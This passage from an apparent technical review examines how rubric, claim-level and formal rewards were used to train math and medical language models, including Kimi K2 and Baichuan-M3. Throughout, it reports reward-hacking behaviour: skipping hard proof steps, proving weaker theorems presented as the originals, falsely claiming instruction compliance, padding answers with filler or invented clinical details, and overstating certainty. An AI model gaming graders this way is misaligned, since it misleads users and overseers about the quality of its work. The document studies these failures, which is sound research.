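| DeepSeekMath-V2 | 57.9 | 60.6 | 75.8 |

On IMO-ProofBench, nearly all of QED-Nano's one-pass gain came from imitation, and the rubric reward added only half a point. On ProofBench, the rubric reward added 11.6 points. Gemini 3 Pro graded both tests and also wrote the marking schemes used in training, so some of that gain could come from QED-Nano learning Gemini's grading preferences. The 10-point gain on IMO-AnswerBench is stronger evidence of improvement, because this test compares final answers with known ones and QED-Nano's training didn't reward final answers alone. The version of QED-Nano that matches DeepSeekMath-V2 writes and combines many attempts, using about 2 million tokens per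 problem instead of 94,000.

An experienced marker from the team read a sample of the proofs and found no clear evidence of reward hacking against Gemini 3 Pro, the grader for the final tests. But the policy had trained against GPT-OSS-20B, so the marker could have missed proofs that exploit weaknesses specific to that model if Gemini marked them correctly.

### How flawed proofs earn marks

The best-documented exploit is skipping the hard part of the argument. When only the final answer is rewarded, models do this with "miracle steps", which jump to the correct answer without a valid derivation. A model can fool a proof grader in the same way if the grader accepts the skipped part as obvious or well known. DeepSeekMath-V2's rubric therefore allows a proof to cite a result from a paper only if it also proves that result.

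A model can also prove an easier statement than the one it was given. *QED* (2026), a system of cooperating agents unrelated to QED-Nano, sometimes added an assumption, weakened the conclusion, or proved only a special case, then presented the result as a proof of the original theorem. Every step of such a proof can be valid, so a grader that checks only the steps may accept it. These agents weren't being trained, but rewarding such proofs during training would reinforce the substitution.

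Impressive presentation also misleads graders. Ma and colleagues found that ProofGrader sometimes gave high marks to proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated methods, even though their central claims were false. The reports on these three training projects don't document a policy learning to exploit graders with assertive wording, such as writing "it clearly follows that" wherever an argument is missing, though it is easy to imagine.

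The evidence on solution length is mixed. The rubric reward against miracle steps made solutions longer, and Mang and colleagues argue that this wasn't an exploit because longer solutions were less likely to be correct (a correlation of −0.24). But hard problems lead to both long solutions and wrong ones, so the grader could still be giving long solutions more credit than they deserve. QED-Nano's human marker and Gemini disagreed sharply only once, over a computation-heavy solution to an IMO problem that contained an algebraic error and too many gaps. The same marker found that the concise style of Nomos-1, a rival model, also made errors harder to detect.

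### Whole proofs, milestones and steps

The training runs grade proofs in different ways, and formal checking adds another:

| Grading | Question | Reward for a nearly complete proof | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole proof | Is the argument valid? | 0 or 0.5 | May overlook a single subtle flaw |
| Milestones | Which listed results does it prove? | Most of the marks | Pays for proofs without the decisive step |
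| Steps | Does each step follow? | 0 if every step must pass | One mistaken verdict rejects a valid proof |
| Formal | Does the code prove the formal statement? | 0 | The statement may not match the problem |

The premise of factored evaluation is that small steps are easier to judge than a whole proof. Mahdavi and colleagues tested this by having a model divide each proof into steps and judge them one at a time. They accepted a proof only if every step passed. The accepted proofs were more often correct than those accepted by whole-proof judging, but the method rejected many more valid proofs and was less accurate overall.

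Splitting up the grading may help weaker graders more than stronger ones. When Ma and colleagues asked first for a list of errors and then for a mark, the average grading error of o4-mini fell from 1.37 to 1.25 points, but that of the stronger o3 rose from 0.96 to 1.07. *QED* instead supports splitting the work by what is being checked. It reports that a single verifier repeatedly missed critical problems when it had to check the problem statement, citations, logic and every step at once, though this was the developers' experience rather than a measured comparison.

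Steps in ordinary proofs are hard to judge partly because writers leave out routine work. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) asks the grader to expand each step into a more detailed argument that follows the same reasoning. For the claim that n² − n is always even, the grader can fill in that n(n − 1) is a product of two consecutive integers, one of which must be even. If it can't expand a step, it flags a possible gap. However, a strong grader might fill a gap that the policy couldn't have filled, and a policy trained on its verdicts could learn to omit difficult steps.

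None of these experiments trains the same prover once with each kind of grading, so the comparison still rests mainly on tests of the graders.

### Formal checking in Lean

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. The verifier in *Ax-Prover* (2025) accepts a Lean proof only if the file has no errors and contains no "sorry", a placeholder for a missing part of the proof. Length and confident wording don't affect the result, and a subtle flaw late in a long proof still causes rejection. Formal proving can also match informal proving on hard problems. Shao and colleagues note that Seed-Prover, which writes formal proofs, solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, as many as DeepSeekMath-V2, which writes informal ones.

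Lean can be too demanding, though, as a reward for a model that reasons in ordinary language. *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries* (2026) tested this on logic problems by requiring a complete Lean proof after the model's written reasoning. Only 13.8% of attempts on one problem set and 4.4% on a harder one earned the reward, which left GRPO with little to learn from. The trained model did worse than one rewarded only for final answers. The proofs that Lean accepted were often a single command invoking Lean's automation, so they didn't show whether the written reasoning was valid.

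More recent work combines the two approaches. *ProofGap* (2026) turns each step of an ordinary solution into a small formal statement and counts the solution as verified only if a model can prove every statement. *LeanPRM* (2026) uses GRPO to train verifiers that judge the steps of ordinary proofs, with supervision from Lean.

Even a perfect formal check can't show that the formal statement matches the original problem. *RAIN* (2026), which proves properties of software in a similar system called Rocq, records the target statement before the agent starts and rejects the proof if the statement has changed. This stops the agent from substituting an easier theorem. It can't detect a mistake in the initial translation, so a person or another model still has to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

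## What developers report about released models

Developers' technical reports are the best source on whether released models were trained with these rewards. Only a description of the training can establish that a model learned from a claim-level reward. A good factuality score isn't enough, because a developer can check the claims in a model's answers and publish the error rate without using those checks in training.

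The reports on Kimi K2, Baichuan-M2 and Baichuan-M3 describe training with claim-by-claim or rubric-based rewards. So does the report on DeepSeekMath-V2, whose reward came from a verifier that graded proofs.

### Kimi K2

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025. The model has about a trillion parameters, far more than the research models in most of the published experiments. Much of its reinforcement learning used tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming. According to *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), for creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 compared pairs of its own answers using a set of rubrics, and the resulting ranking determined the reward.

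The core criteria in these rubrics ask for a clear and relevant answer, natural conversation, and a neutral tone without flattery. One stricter rule forbids opening with praise for the user or the question, and another forbids explaining why the answer is good. Moonshot's data team also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of instruction. Most of the rubrics aren't lists of facts for one prompt. K2 weighs all the criteria itself, so the method resembles Gunjal and colleagues' single rating against a whole rubric more than their weighted sum.

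The team introduced the two stricter rules to prevent reward hacking. The second targets the behavior seen in *AdvancedIF*, where a policy added assurances that it had followed every instruction. K2's training on complicated instructions also included a separate check for false claims of compliance. The team doesn't report how often K2 made such claims or how many the check caught.

K2 grades its own answers, so its grading has to improve as its writing does. The team kept training the grader on K2's answers to problems with checkable results, expecting better judgement there to carry over to subjective tasks. But a model can learn to recognize a correct calculation without learning to recognize a good story, and the team reports no measurement of whether the improvement carried over.

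DeepSeek-V3 judged its own answers before K2 did. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes combining the model's verdicts by voting and using the result as feedback on open-ended questions. On RewardBench, a test of choosing the better answer, taking the majority of six verdicts raised the model's accuracy from 87.0% to 89.6%.

The closest thing to a claim-level reward in K2's training is a judge that looks for unsupported factual sentences. Moonshot trained it to check each sentence against material already in the conversation, such as a document or tool output, and used it as a reward model. Unlike VeriScore, it doesn't search the web, so it can't detect errors in that material. It also checks whole sentences instead of atomic claims.

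K2 scored 88.5 on FACTS Grounding, which tests whether answers stick to a supplied document, compared with 79.2 for GPT-4.1 and 68.3 for a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3. On SimpleQA, where the model has to recall facts without a document, K2 answered 31.0% correctly and GPT-4.1 answered 42.3%. The judge covers only the first of these tasks, so the results are what we would expect if the reward worked. However, the three models differ in many other ways, and FACTS Grounding inspired the judge's design.

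Moonshot also used rubrics outside reinforcement learning, to select examples for K2 to imitate. A language model checked simulated tool-use conversations against each task's rubric, and Moonshot kept only those that met the success criteria.

#### A reward against hedging

The Kimi team acknowledges that its rubrics may favour answers that sound confident. The grader often penalizes disclaimers such as "I might be wrong" as uninformative and rewards a single, decisive answer when a user asks for a recommendation. The team warns that K2 may therefore overstate its certainty.

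*LoGU* trained models to do the opposite. If K2 is uncertain about when Ida Brenner was born, admitting the doubt could lower its ranking, whereas inventing a year would lower it only if the grader noticed the error. The sentence-level judge would help only if the conversation contained information K2 could base the date on.

On 17 July 2025, K2 ranked fifth overall and first among open models on LMSYS Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers. The ranking was based on more than 3,000 votes, which are independent of Moonshot's rubrics. The team credits its self-critique method with broad improvements in writing, reasoning and understanding what users want, but *Kimi K2 Technical Report* doesn't compare K2 with a version trained without that method. Pre-training, imitation data or the rewards for checkable tasks could account for any of these gains. The report is good evidence that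 rubric rewards can be part of training at this scale, but it provides very little evidence of how much they improved the model.

### Clinical rubrics in Baichuan-M2

Baichuan, another Chinese developer, built Baichuan-M2 for medicine from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. *Baichuan-M2* (2025) describes a separate model that writes the rubrics. Physicians selected criteria for a set of example cases and gave each criterion a weight from −10 to 10. Language models expanded these examples into a larger training set for the rubric writer. In the last stage of training, M2 talked to a simulated patient, and the rubric writer wrote new criteria for each part of the conversation.

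Baichuan tested the rubric writer by comparing the criteria it wrote with those that medical experts chose for 100 cases, and found 92.7% consistency. GPT-4.1 matched the criteria, counting two as consistent if they belonged to the same dimension of quality. The figure therefore doesn't show that the criteria required the same facts or had suitable weights.

Baichuan's grader had trouble with criteria that describe bad behaviour. Given a criterion such as "Recommends butter for a burn" (a made-up example), it tended to judge whether the answer was good instead of whether it recommended butter. Baichuan fixed this by writing separate grading instructions for desirable and undesirable behaviour. The badly worded pitfall criteria in *Rubrics as Rewards* could cause the same problem.

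The policy also began to "cover everything", which made answers long and repetitive. Baichuan added a bonus of

4 / √(length),

so an answer of 400 tokens earns 0.2 and one of 1,600 tokens earns 0.1. The bonus applies only when the scores in a group of answers are already high enough, and only to the better answers in that group. The team reports that answers then became shorter while scores on a sample of HealthBench questions kept rising.

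M2 scored 34.7 on the hard part of HealthBench. The only other model above 32 was GPT-5, at 46.2. However, HealthBench also uses rubrics, and M2 had learned from medical textbooks and two million examples before the rubric stage, so its final score doesn't show how much each of these contributed.

Baichuan was less positive about M2's rewards five months later. In *Baichuan-M3* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), the developers write that the M2 method was highly susceptible to reward hacking, including verbosity, defensive stock phrases and invented details. Once M2 met the common criteria, it added rarer clinical details for the remaining credit, which raised the risk of errors. The developers blame rubrics written from the question alone, because these stay the same however the policy changes. They don't report how common the hacking was.

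### Claim checks in Baichuan-M3

Training for Baichuan-M3, a 235-billion-parameter model, combines a rubric reward with a claim-level reward. The rubric changes during training. An agent looks for faults in high-scoring answers and drafts criteria that penalize those faults, and medical experts approve or reject the drafts. A new criterion is added only if answers often violate it, and is removed once they almost never do.

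For the claim checks, an 8-billion-parameter model extracts atomic claims from the answer. A search agent then searches sources such as clinical guidelines until it has enough evidence to label each claim as supported, refuted or uncertain. Baichuan trained the extractor to imitate GPT-5 because GPT-5 was too slow for online training. The extractor found 72.8% of the claims that GPT-5 found, so a false claim among the rest would not affect the reward.

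Searching separately for each of thousands of claims at every training step would also have been too slow. Different answers to one question repeat many of the same claims, so the system stores old verdicts and reuses them for claims with the same or similar wording, which avoids about 85% of the searches. The team concedes that the system may treat two claims with slightly different dosages as equivalent, which is a serious error in medicine. They say a later step deals with this, but that step also groups claims by similarity, so it is hard to see how it would distinguish the two doses.

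#### What the formula rewards

The factual part of the reward is

R_fact = −Σ(w × b) / Σw,

where b is 1 for a refuted or uncertain claim and 0 for a supported one. The weight w is the claim's greatest similarity to any sentence in the answer. Before this calculation, the system merges claims that mean nearly the same thing.

Baichuan intended the formula to prevent padding, but it removes only the benefit of repeating claims, not of adding new filler. Suppose an answer has ten claims of equal weight, two of them unsupported, so R_fact is −0.2. Adding ten rewordings of one true claim changes nothing, because they merge. Adding ten different true filler claims of the same weight would halve the penalty to −0.1. The weights don't prevent this, because they measure how closely a claim matches the answer's text, not how much it matters to the patient. A filler claim that has a sentence to itself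 closely matches that sentence, so it gets a high weight.

The team also wanted to avoid a policy that becomes too cautious to say anything useful. The penalty therefore takes effect only when an answer does well on the rubric. With s as the rubric score,

R = s + λ × R_fact, where λ = σ(10 × (s − 0.85) / 0.2).

These are the rewards for answers in which 5% or 20% of the claims, by weight, are unsupported:

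| Rubric score | λ | Reward with 5% unsupported | Reward with 20% unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.001 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| 0.80 | 0.076 | 0.796 | 0.785 |
| 0.90 | 0.924 | 0.854 | 0.715 |
| 1.00 | 0.999 | 0.950 | 0.800 |

At a rubric score of 0.70, errors barely reduce the reward, so the claim checks hardly affect training on a hard question where no sampled answer scores much higher. In the last column, where a fifth of the claims are unsupported, raising the rubric score from 0.80 to 0.90 lowers the reward from 0.785 to 0.715, so the policy would earn more reward by leaving a criterion unmet. This can happen whenever more than 8% of the claims are unsupported. The policy can also avoid the penalty by correcting its claims, and the team doesn't report whether it ever left criteria unmet instead.

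#### A comparison with and without the claim checks

Unlike the other two reports, *Baichuan-M3* includes a version of the model trained without the factual reward:

| Model | HealthBench | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M2 | 60.1 | 5.73% | 5.43% |
| Baichuan-M3 without the factual reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

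Baichuan reports that the factual reward cut the share of refuted claims by 48% and the share of uncertain ones by 43%, while lowering the HealthBench score by 1.1 points. It also says its model had the lowest hallucination rate of those it compared, but that ranking depends on counting an uncertain claim as half an error, because GPT-5.2 had slightly fewer refuted claims.

A second comparison, which started from an earlier version of M3, tracked errors during training. With the rubric reward alone, the hallucination rate rose to about 8%. Rubric training also led to more false claims in the Scale AI runs. Subtracting a plain claim penalty, without the merging, weights or gate, lowered the rate but also sharply lowered the HealthBench score. The full method ended near 3.5%, with a HealthBench score about 1.5 points below that of the rubric reward alone.

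This is the best evidence in these reports that a claim-level reward changed a large released model. But the hallucination test uses the same kind of pipeline as the reward, except that GPT-5 extracts the claims and the search agent can't reuse stored verdicts. The team reports no human check of the labels and no repeated runs, and doesn't name the model that grades the rubrics. It also doesn't give the number of claims per answer, so filler could have produced some of the improvement.

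Baichuan also tested whether the claims matched what the model believed. The match rate was 88.3% for supported claims. For refuted claims, it rose to 44.9% with the factual reward, and the team concludes that the remaining errors are predominantly "honest" mistakes, meaning false statements that the model believes. That conclusion is too strong, because fewer than half of the refuted claims matched the model's beliefs. Still, the rise fits the view that such training teaches a model to stay within what it knows rather than giving it new knowledge.

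#### Repeated questions to patients

M3 also has to question patients before it makes a diagnosis. In Baichuan's tests, GRPO with a rubric reward for the whole conversation steadily raised the rubric score, but the model repeated more questions. Lowering this reward reduced the repetition but made the questioning much less logical.

Baichuan adopted a method that penalizes only the exchange at fault. It multiplies the conversation's reward by about 0.1 for an exchange with a repeated question, or about 0.9 for one with stiff phrasing, and compares the result with the group's average reward before penalties. Suppose a conversation earns 0.8 in a group with a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A normal exchange gets an advantage of +1, a stiffly worded one gets +0.2, and one with a repeated question gets (0.08 − 0.7)/0.1 = −6.2. As graded by GPT-5, repetition fell and the questioning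 stayed coherent, so locating the fault helped here, as it did in the experiments that rewarded single sentences or claims.

On Baichuan's own benchmark of 303 cases, M3 scored 74.9 for questioning patients, 12.4 points above GPT-5.2 and more than 20 above physicians with at least five years' experience. The benchmark mainly measures how much of a checklist the questions cover, with an average of 29 items per case. Baichuan had trained M3 on rubrics for the same task. An experienced physician may lose credit for skipping a question whose answer wouldn't change the diagnosis.
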